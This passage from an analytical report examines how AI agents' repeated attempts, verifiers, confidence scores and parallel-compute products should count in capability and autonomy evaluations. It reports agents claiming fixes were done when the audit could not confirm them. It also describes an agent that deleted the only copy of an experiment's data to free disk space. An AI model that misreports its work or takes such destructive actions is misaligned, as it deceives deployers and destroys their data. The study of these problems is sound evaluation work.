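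Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They trained very small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they could control what each model had seen. The first stage, pre-training, covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems in that range. It did raise pass@128 on longer problems, as long as the reinforcement learning problems were slightly harder than the pre-training ones. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to train on tasks that a model fails at pass@1 but solves at pass@k. That advice supports the regulator's concern, because developers who follow it would use a model's rare successes to choose what to train it on next.

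Most of this evidence concerns models that answer in one go. But for agents that use tools, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found that training widened the range of solvable tasks. The questions required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the base agent solved 77 of 100 and the trained agent 81. On mathematics without tools, both solved 84. A difference of four questions is weak evidence, particularly because a question with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts. Zhu and colleagues provide broader support from four interactive benchmarks, where their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as k grew. The advantage shrank or disappeared when they allowed only a few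 steps per attempt.

### Why pass@k does not forecast later performance

Milletarì and Kundu warn that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training". Their own model behaved much as Yue and colleagues would have expected, so they are warning against treating such a pattern as a rule.

The evidence supports the warning that pass@k is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a model can do after training. In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, a model went from zero to complete success. Training can also make a model lose solutions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results from sampling 1,024 answers per question from a model before and after training on mathematics. The number of problems with at least one correct answer fell from 27 to 25 out of 30 on the 2024 competition exam and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 exam. For a different model, the same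 kind of training lowered the 2025 figure from 20 to 18.

The evidence on whether pass@k predicts the results of training is mixed. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, and proposed using it to predict, with little compute, whether training would help. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found that models which almost never showed the target behaviour failed to learn it from a pass-or-fail reward. But in *RL Starts before RL* (2026), two starting models with nearly identical pass@64 scores, 80.4% and 80.0%, had benchmark averages of 51.9 and 59.2 after training. Pass@k may well distinguish models that differ greatly in ability but not similar ones. When a model is close to an autonomy line, evaluators need the finer distinction.

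Even where training turns rare successes into regular ones, it may do so for only some of them. Yue and colleagues found that a base model's pass@256 exceeded the trained model's pass@1 by more than 40 percentage points with every training algorithm they tried. A regulator who used pass@256 to forecast the trained model's single-attempt success rate would have overestimated it by that much. A high pass@k is a good reason to investigate a model further, most directly by training a copy on similar tasks and measuring how often it then succeeds at the first attempt.

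## When agents and deployers can tell a success from a failure

How easily anyone can recognise a successful attempt depends on the task. On some tasks, the computer shows within seconds that an attempt succeeded, while on others nobody will ever be sure.

| How success shows | Example task | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The environment signals it at once | Break into a practice server and read a secret string hidden there | Nothing |
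| A machine can check the whole result | Write a formal proof that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4n + 3 | State the theorem correctly |
| A machine can check part of the result | Write a program that merges duplicate customer records | Write tests, then look for faults they miss |
| Only costly expert review can check it | Design a new test of AI models' abilities | Read and judge each design |
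| It becomes known late or never | Choose a research direction for the next two years | Wait, and guess where the alternatives would have led |

The practice server is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the designers of a security test plant a string (the flag) that only a successful intruder can read. An agent that finds the flag doesn't need anyone to confirm its success. It can keep trying within a single attempt and stop when it finds the flag, so one long attempt may achieve much of what several short ones would. For the formal proof, a program called a proof checker tests every logical step. It doesn't test whether the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind, but she has to check that only once, however many proofs the agent writes.

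Tests for the customer-record program might cover misspelt names and old addresses but not twins who share a surname, a birthday and a home. An attempt that fails a sound test is wrong, but several attempts can pass every test and still treat the twins differently from one another. Some requirements never reach the tests or the agent. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR evaluated agents on real issues from open-source software projects and considered whether the issue descriptions might depend on emails or chat messages that the agents couldn't see. METR was confident that they did not, because developers on those projects discuss their work in public, which companies with private code often don't do.

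An expert with enough time could find out whether a new test of AI models measures what it should. A research direction is harder to judge. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common argument about research taste, that even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter, and only time and real-world impact can. A deployer who receives ten proposed directions and follows one will eventually learn something about that one, but perhaps nothing about the other nine.

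Experts can still give an opinion in advance, but they often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a Claude model, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were strong. Even on these pairs, *TASTE* estimates that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference only 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These figures measure agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

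### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested how repeatable agents' results are and whether agents recognise their own successes. They evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 questions with short factual answers that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. From the airline part of τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

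Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for models that allowed it, so that differences between runs would come from sources other than random token sampling. They measured the consistency of each task's results with the formula (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate, and averaged the scores over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent solved it on all five attempts or on none, 0.36 if it solved it on one or four, and 0.04 if it solved it on two or three. An agent that fails every task therefore also scores 1, so the measure has to accompany a success rate.

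If p is the true success rate on a task, the formula puts consistency below 1 by 4p(1 − p), exactly twice the gap between pass@2 and pass^2. When consistency is low, an agent's score therefore depends heavily on whether one success is enough or every attempt must succeed. Estimating consistency from five attempts makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0, but its expected score is 0.2.

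An earlier consistency formula on the project's *Methodology* page gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as three. Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after readers spotted the mistake. With the corrected formula, consistency was still low across all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

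### Calibration, discrimination and selection

When an agent's results are inconsistent, selecting among its runs can help a lot, provided that the agent can tell its good runs from its bad ones. To test whether agents can do this, Rabanser and colleagues showed each agent the full record of its work after every task and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They scored the answers in two main ways.

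*Calibration* is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. If a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence on many runs, about 80% of them succeed. *Discrimination* is the tendency to report higher confidence on successful runs than on failed ones. To measure it, an evaluator pairs every successful run with every failed run and calculates the percentage of pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

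Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts and reports 60% confidence after every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but a deployer can't use its reports to tell which attempts worked. Another agent with the same success rate reports 95% confidence after each success and 90% after each failure. This agent is badly overconfident, but a deployer who picks the attempt with the highest confidence will pick a success whenever there is one. If each agent makes five independent attempts at a task, a deployer who selects by confidence has a 60% chance of picking a success from the first agent and a 99% chance from the second.

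For two attempts at the same task, the value of discrimination is easy to calculate. If both succeed, any choice is right, and if both fail, any choice is wrong. Only the mixed pairs matter. Let a be the probability that the successful attempt in a mixed pair gets the higher confidence. Then:

- chance that the selected attempt succeeds = pass^2 + a × (pass@2 − pass^2)

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, two attempts both succeed 25% of the time (pass^2), and at least one succeeds 75% of the time (pass@2). Suppose the agent or deployer selects one of the two attempts and, when only one has succeeded, picks it with probability a. The selected attempt then succeeds with probability 25% + 50% × a. This is 50% when a is 50%, the same as a single attempt, and 65% when a is 80%. It reaches 75% only with perfect discrimination. Calibration doesn't appear in the formula. If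 Fable 5's 60% agreement on research proposals carried over to telling successes from failures, choosing between two attempts would raise the success rate from 50% to 55%.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The *Key Findings* on the project's dashboard describe an agent whose confidence scores are well calibrated but that still can't separate its correct results from its incorrect ones.

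Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but from almost nothing. The researchers also examined how much the success rate rises if a user accepts only the runs with the highest confidence. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than picking runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest ability to flag their own failures. On GAIA, most models had some of this ability, even though discrimination there was not improving. The τ-bench set has only 26 tasks, so small differences between models may be noise.

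Even a good discrimination score in this study would not show that an agent can choose among its own attempts, because the score compares runs on different tasks. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the others, and report those figures as its confidence. Its discrimination score would be 90%, since most of its successes would come from the easy tasks and most of its failures from the hard ones. But its confidence would be the same on all ten attempts at any one task, so it couldn't help anyone choose between them.

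The score can help a user decide when to accept a result and when to check it or do the work herself. Selecting among attempts is a different problem, for which an evaluator would have to compare confidence across attempts at the same task. Chen and colleagues in effect did this with Codex in 2021, and choosing by the model's own token probabilities captured about a sixth of the available gain. Models have improved greatly since then, so that figure is weak evidence about current agents.

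### Claims that the work is done

Agents in ordinary use tend to finish by saying the job is done, and seldom give a confidence score. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked such statements on AITRAP, a platform they operate where AI agents work on shared problems. A coordinating account announces fixes to the software and marks them as passed. Lei and Lei extracted ten claims about changes to particular files from 179 announcements made between late August and mid-October, and searched the code for each. They could not confirm four of the ten in the file the announcement named.

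This is weaker evidence of false completion than a 40% failure rate suggests, because none of the four unconfirmed fixes was clearly missing. Two were in a different file. One was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that the search had left out. The code for the fourth was present, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own negative verdict. However, the audit checked only whether the code was present and did not run it, so the six confirmed fixes may not all work.

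The audit also covered only ten claims. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 12% to 74%. The human author operates the account that made the announcements, so it is unclear how many of the claims an AI wrote. The audit still shows that a precise statement of success can send a reader to the wrong place. Lei and Lei also cite a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, which found significant gaps between what agents claimed to know and what they knew.

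An agent's tendency to make false claims matters more when the agent rarely succeeds. Suppose an agent announces success after every successful attempt and after 30% of its failures. If it succeeds 80% of the time, 93% of its announcements are true. If it succeeds 10% of the time, only 27% are true, although its tendency to make false claims hasn't changed. Pass@k raises the score most for agents with low success rates, and a deployer has the least reason to believe those agents' announcements. If an agent announces success after all ten attempts, the deployer can't use the announcements to choose between them, even if one attempt succeeded.

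### Checkable work and judgment in METR's November 2026 results

AI progress has been especially strong on work that machines can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, measured models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. On METR's original tasks, this length had been doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

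The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

According to the summary, METR's employees considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but METR graded those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff. METR's grades are the safer guide, and based on them, the work is improving but still close to the borderline. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

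The usual explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up, but it similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

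For repeated attempts, the philosophical arguments may matter as much as the evaluation designs. A deployer with ten borderline designs might well have a good one among them, but would need an expert or a model with good judgment to find it. If models are worse than people at judging arguments and research proposals, agents are least able to choose among their attempts on the tasks where human checking is most expensive. The evidence for this weakness comes from a few tasks, and newer models may narrow the gap.

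### What checking costs the deployer

In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying results. People accept this work when checks are fast. Coding assistants have spread widely despite their mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues attribute this spread to having a person review the code before it takes effect.

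Expert review takes much longer. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging entries to a three-day event on AI incidents, where the organisers allowed 20 to 30 minutes per report. At that rate, reviewing all 234 entries once would take 78 to 117 hours. Schipper judged eight reports and found the time about right, but had trouble applying the same standard to each one. He checked his scores with a script and found that his standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. A deployer who reads ten attempts in a row may also become more lenient, and accept the ninth for that reason.

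It might seem that a deployer could make up for slow checks by asking for more attempts, but this doesn't work. Suppose she could do the task herself in h hours, each check takes v hours, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. She checks the attempts one at a time, stops at the first good one, and does the work herself if all k have failed. She will make pass@k / p checks on average, so:

- expected time = v × pass@k / p + h × (1 − pass@k)
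- expected time saved = pass@k × (h − v / p)

She saves time only if v is less than p × h, the same break-even point as for the engineer with ten bridge designs. That condition doesn't include k, so more attempts make her gain or loss larger but can't turn a loss into a gain.

If an agent succeeds 10% of the time on a six-hour task, using it saves time only when each check takes the person checking less than 36 minutes. With 30-minute checks, ten attempts save her 39 minutes on average. With 45-minute checks, they add 59 minutes, even though pass@10 is 65% in both cases. This calculation favors the agent because it assumes that she never makes a mistake and can stop at the first good attempt. If she has to read all ten attempts to choose the best, 45-minute checks will take her seven and a half hours, which is longer than the six hours she would need to do the task herself.

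*Benchmarking Real Work*, a LessWrong post, argues that benchmarks such as METR's HCAST contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and may therefore overestimate what models can do on long tasks. The post proposes turning software engineers' ordinary work into test tasks, because an engineer who has just solved a problem can grade an agent's solution with far less effort than someone starting from scratch. That would help evaluators, but a deployer usually gives a task to an agent because she hasn't done it herself. Her checks will take longer than the engineer's, so evaluators who record checking times should use people who haven't already solved the problem.

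## Choosing the best of many attempts with a learned verifier

A deployer who doesn't have time to read ten patches can have a model read them instead. This learned verifier costs far less than an expert and can judge work that no unit test or proof checker covers, but it makes mistakes. An agent that relies on one usually scores between its single-attempt success rate and its pass@k, though a poor verifier can lower its score below the single-attempt rate.

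### Accepting, rejecting and ranking

In *best-of-n*, an agent makes n attempts at a task and submits the one that a verifier selects. The procedure depends on whether the verifier evaluates each attempt separately or compares attempts with each other.

A verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt works in a loop. The agent makes an attempt, and if the verifier accepts it, the software submits it and stops. Otherwise the agent starts over, up to a limit of n attempts. If the verifier rejects all n, the software can report that the task is unfinished.

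A ranking verifier scores each attempt, and the software submits the one with the highest score. The agent has to make all n attempts first, and the software submits one even if all n are wrong. The maintainer with the leap-year bug would therefore always receive a patch, whereas a verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt might reject all ten. A developer can combine the methods by ranking the attempts and submitting the top one only if it reaches a set minimum score.

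### The limit set by false positives

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct attempt with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the false positive rate. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives:

- chance that an accepted attempt is correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

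The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If the verifier rejects the first six attempts and accepts the seventh, the seventh is no more likely to be correct than if it had come first. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept something, but they can't make an accepted attempt more trustworthy. If a = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt, then:

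- chance of submitting a correct attempt within n = (1 − (1 − a)^n) × pt / a

As n grows, the first factor approaches 1 and the success rate approaches its ceiling, pt / a. The table shows results for an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct attempts.

| False positive rate f | Ceiling | Best-of-10 | Best-of-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
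| 20% | 33.3% | 31.9% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% | 66.6% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 90.4% |
| 0% | 100% | 61.1% | 99.1% |
| Pass@k, for comparison | 100% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

In the top row, t equals f, so the verifier accepts wrong and correct attempts at the same rate, and the formula gives p. If f is zero, every accepted attempt is correct, and the success rate falls short of pass@n only because the verifier rejects some correct attempts. If t is also 100%, best-of-n equals pass@n.

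Acceptance by the verifier multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by t/f. The agent in the table starts with odds of 1 to 9. A false positive rate of 20% multiplies them by 4.5, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of being correct. A rate of 1% multiplies them by 90, which gives 10 to 1, or 91%. If the agent's success rate were 1% instead of 10%, an attempt accepted by this same verifier would be correct only 48% of the time, so an agent that rarely succeeds needs a much better verifier.

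With ranking, generating more attempts can eventually lower the success rate, not just stop raising it. Suppose 30% of an agent's attempts are correct and the verifier scores them 8. Most incorrect attempts score 5, but one attempt in 200 contains a mistake that the verifier scores 10. Best-of-10 succeeds 92% of the time, best-of-100 61%, and best-of-400 only 13%, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an incorrect attempt that scores 10 and is therefore chosen over the correct ones.

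### Majority voting

Majority voting selects an answer without any verifier. The agent attempts a question many times, and the most common final answer wins, even if it has less than half the votes. This works if the agent's wrong answers are spread across many possibilities. For example, if an agent is right 30% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the correct answer will usually win.

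Voting can make an agent less accurate when its wrong answers agree. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) calculate the effect for an agent that answers correctly 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and gives no usable answer otherwise. If the wrong answer is always the same, a vote over 16 attempts is correct 7.4% of the time, compared with 30% for a single attempt. If the errors are spread evenly over 32 different answers, the vote is correct 88.7% of the time. The agent's pass@16 is 99.7% in both cases.

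More votes only make the outcome more certain. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that voting approaches perfect accuracy if the correct answer is the most probable one, and approaches zero if some wrong answer is more probable. If the correct answer has probability p and a wrong one has a higher probability q, the chance that N votes select the correct answer is at most:

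- e^(−N(√q − √p)²)

With p at 30% and q at 60%, the bound for 100 votes is below 0.6%. Voting therefore does little to help an agent that succeeds once in ten runs, unless its nine failures are nearly all different.

Developers can sometimes deliberately make a model's errors vary between attempts. Li and Li gave a model a word-sorting task and shuffled the order of the input words for each attempt. Accuracy on any one attempt stayed about the same, but voting accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points because the model no longer made the same mistakes each time.

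Voting also requires answers that software can match. Two solutions to an arithmetic problem match if both give 42, but ten patches for the calendar program would almost certainly differ in their text, even if several were correct. Software could run all ten on the same inputs and group those that behave alike, but someone would still have to choose inputs that reveal the leap-year fault. If most of the patches contained the same mistake, the largest group would be wrong. Designs for experiments and repairs to a live database are even harder to match.

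A verifier can be combined with a vote. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, prove that neither voting nor best-of-n is guaranteed to keep its accuracy as the number of attempts grows. They propose discarding rare answers and then choosing the highest-scoring remaining answer, and prove that this method has the guarantee under their assumptions. Discarding rare answers removes occasional mistakes that the verifier scores highly, but also removes rare successes unless the agent makes enough attempts for them to recur.

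### Early results from mathematics and short programs

The decline at large n appeared in one of the first experiments with trained verifiers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school mathematics problems. They labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. On new problems, they generated 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion parameters that answered once.

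Accuracy rose as Cobbe and colleagues generated more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to find solutions that fooled the verifier. They partly countered this by taking a vote among the final answers of the highest-scoring solutions.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended repeated sampling to as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. In its best-known result, on a set of real software issues called SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The paper used the benchmark's tests as an automatic verifier, so an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed them, and no separate method was needed to pick out the correct attempt.

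That treatment is too generous for a deployer, because the 56% is a pass@250 score, which she could match only with tests as good as the benchmark's own. Brown and colleagues found that even those tests could give different results on the same patch for 11.3% of the issues. They also checked 122 competition programming problems and found that 35 had tests that failed at least one solution listed as correct.

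They also tested ways of selecting answers to mathematics problems without automatic checks: voting, a reward model (a model trained to score the quality of answers) and a combination of the two. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the share for which these methods selected a correct answer improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. Li and Li found the same pattern when they reanalysed the published answers of a larger model. From 16 to 1,024 attempts, the share of problems with a correct answer rose from 80.0% to 95.2%, while the share that voting got right stayed near 60%.

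Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare correct answers were lucky guesses, which no verifier could have recognised from the reasoning. They read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer to a school mathematics problem and found sound reasoning in 96 of them. Most of the solutions therefore contained evidence that the answer was correct, but the reward model of the time failed to use it.

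### When false positives cost something

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling directly. They used the tests in HumanEval, the benchmark of short programming problems that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, as the verifier, and the much larger set of tests for the same problems in HumanEval+ as the ground truth. They counted a program as a false positive if it passed the first set and failed the second.

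They generated at least 200 programs per problem from each model and calculated how often a program that passed the ordinary tests was correct. Weaker models had higher false positive rates. For several of them, a program that had passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. The formula predicts part of this, since a lower p reduces the share of accepted attempts that are correct even if f stays the same.

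The false positives included ordinary programming mistakes. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. In many of their settings, it was below ten. The best number was much higher for some models, such as the Code Llama family, when the penalty was small, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

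More attempts can increase the share of false positives even though the formula for the ceiling doesn't contain n, because the formula applies to one task at a time and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and 2% of the time on the rest, and a verifier accepts all correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. With one attempt per task, 7% of submissions are wrong. With up to 50, the share rises to 36%, because the agent finishes the easy tasks almost immediately and later attempts go to the hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. If a correct submission scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4, the average score per task falls from 0.29 to −0.77.

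These experiments used short functions and human-written tests. Stroebl and colleagues point out that deployers seldom have such tests and would often have to generate them automatically, and that generated tests could also lead a verifier to reject correct programs. They did not study ranking. Their general conclusion doesn't depend on the age of the models, because any verifier with a false positive rate above zero limits accuracy to below 100%.

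### Verifiers for software agents

A verifier checking an agent's work may receive the patch alone or the whole record of the attempt, with every command and its output. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt an ordinary language model to read the records of two attempts at the same task and score each from 1 to 20. They average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so two attempts with the same printed score of 15 can come out at 14.6 and 15.2. The software compares the attempts in pairs and submits the one that does best across the comparisons.

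In one of their examples, an agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and returned the same results. In one attempt, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with that of the new query. In another, it made a new database and never compared the two queries on the real one. Both new queries were faster, but only the first was correct, and the verifier detected the missing comparison.

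In tests on pairs of attempts with one success and one failure, the verifier picked the success at most 78.3% of the time. For an agent that succeeds on half its attempts, choosing between two attempts with that accuracy would raise the success rate from 50% to about 64%. Running the verifier 16 times instead of once raised its accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4%. Repetition removes random errors, so most of the remaining errors must be ones the verifier makes consistently.

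The table compares single-attempt success, selection by a verifier and pass@n. The last column gives the share of the possible improvement that the verifier achieved. In the Codex-S row, the 2021 model uses its own token probabilities to choose among short Python functions. The other rows give results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues.

| Source of the attempts | n | Pass@1 | Best-of-n | Pass@n | Share of the gap |
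|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S | 100 | 37.7% | 44.5% | 77.5% | 17% |
| Kwok and colleagues | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| *Agentic Rubrics*, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| *Agentic Rubrics*, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |

The last two rows come from *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026). In its method, one agent explores the program's code and writes a checklist for a good fix, and a model then scores each patch against the checklist without running any tests. This captured more than half of the possible improvement, but the verification used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are much stronger than the two models that wrote the patches. A deployer with access to those stronger models might get better results by having them write the patch. Kwok and colleagues started from much stronger attempts, which left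 less to gain. Their improvement of 2.1 points is about ten more issues resolved out of 500.

Small specialised verifiers can also help strong agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in more than two thousand records of agents' work. They used this kind of data to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier. When Scout selected among an agent's attempts, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench, where the rate went up by 2.4 points to 78.0%, and on BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, where it went up by 3.1 points to 53.2%. The BixBench gain is the smallest relative to the room for improvement, but it may be the most informative, because Scout's training included no scientific work.

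Large general models were poor at the same job. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed attempt, and even the best found it in fewer than a third of cases. Judging only whether an attempt had failed was easier, but each model either flagged too many correct attempts (a low t in the formula) or missed too many failures (a high f).

### Whether an autonomy score should include the verifier

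The argument for scoring an agent on best-of-n is that it credits only selection that a deployer can carry out. A deployer who runs the same verifier can get the same result on similar tasks, including the verifier's mistakes. The work still counts as autonomous because the verifier is software. An agent that people will run with a verifier fits neither pass@k, which assumes that a correct attempt is always chosen if there is one, nor pass@1, which assumes that no choice is possible.

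The main objection is that the score depends on both the model and the verifier. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three verifiers on attempts by the same agent, which had a single-attempt success rate of 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified. With eight attempts to choose from, the success rate was 59.4% and 59.6% using two older verifiers, and 68.2% using a new one that works through a simulated check of the patch before giving a verdict. If a regulator had set an autonomy threshold of 65%, the new verifier would have put the agent over it with no change to the model.

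A weak verifier can also push an agent's score below its single-attempt score. When Rahman and colleagues had other verifiers select from the same attempts on Terminal-Bench, one reached 84.3% and another 80.9%, slightly below the 81.8% expected from a random choice. A developer that wanted a low score could use a weak verifier and describe the test as realistic.

*LatentSift* (2026) describes a filter that examines a model's internal activity during an attempt and compares it with 1,383 earlier successes and 1,383 earlier failures. The developer or a thief who has copied the weights can use this filter, but a customer who only sends requests to the model over the internet can't. The same agent may therefore need different best-of-n scores depending on which users the regulator is worried about.

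A best-of-n result therefore means little unless the evaluator names the verifier, the number of attempts and the people who could use that verifier. Publishing t and f also helps, because a deployer whose tasks are harder than the benchmark can then work out how far to trust an accepted attempt. When a better verifier appears, the evaluator can apply it to the stored attempts without running the agent again, much as *LatentSift* compares verifiers on one pool of 8,000 attempts for each agent. That makes it practical to update a score every few months, although a legal duty that depends on the latest verifier would be awkward for a developer that has already released its model.

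Like pass@k, a best-of-n score leaves out any damage the agent does along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted a directory containing the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored that attempt as solved, and a verifier that checks only the finished project could choose it too.

Best-of-n is not always clearly distinct from a single attempt, because developers can build selection by a learned verifier into the attempt itself. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes an agent with a verifier that scores each proposed action before the agent takes it. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes several alternatives and takes the one with the highest score. The agent still goes through the task only once, so this counts as one attempt, and its pass@1 includes any improvement from the verifier.

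### Products that run attempts in parallel

Some commercial products also use extra computing power to pursue several lines of work at the same time, which OpenAI calls "parallel test time compute", and then return one answer. This looks like a single attempt to the user, but it may be closer to best-of-n applied to the underlying model, though OpenAI's safety documents don't explain how the software selects or combines the results.

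OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report released with the model, uses the name gpt-5-thinking-pro for gpt-5-thinking run in this setting. At the start of the part on disallowed content, deception and similar behaviour, OpenAI wrote that it considered the safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the parallel version and "did not rerun these evaluations in the parallel test time compute setting". It made an exception for its biological capability tests, because parallel computing can raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold.

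The proxy is used because both versions have the same underlying model. For a tendency such as refusing dangerous requests, this reasoning is plausible but not certain. If a model gives an unsafe answer 1% of the time, at least one of eight independent answers will be unsafe 7.7% of the time. A selector that favors detailed, helpful answers could pick the unsafe one more often than chance. The product could also be safer than the model alone if its selector recognizes unsafe answers. An evaluator can only find out how the selector affects safety by testing the product.

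The argument is weaker for capabilities, because the purpose of the parallel setting is to improve performance. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a LessWrong post about GPT-5.4 Pro ("SOTA" means state of the art), argues that parallel computing makes a model meaningfully more capable in areas relevant to catastrophic risk, and that outsiders should test the stronger system. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for the Pro version, so outsiders had no results to examine, though OpenAI may have run tests.

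OpenAI has since qualified its position. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) says that the company "generally" treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. This rule is better because it directs testing to the cases where parallel attempts matter most, but OpenAI must still predict how much the setting will change a result before measuring it.

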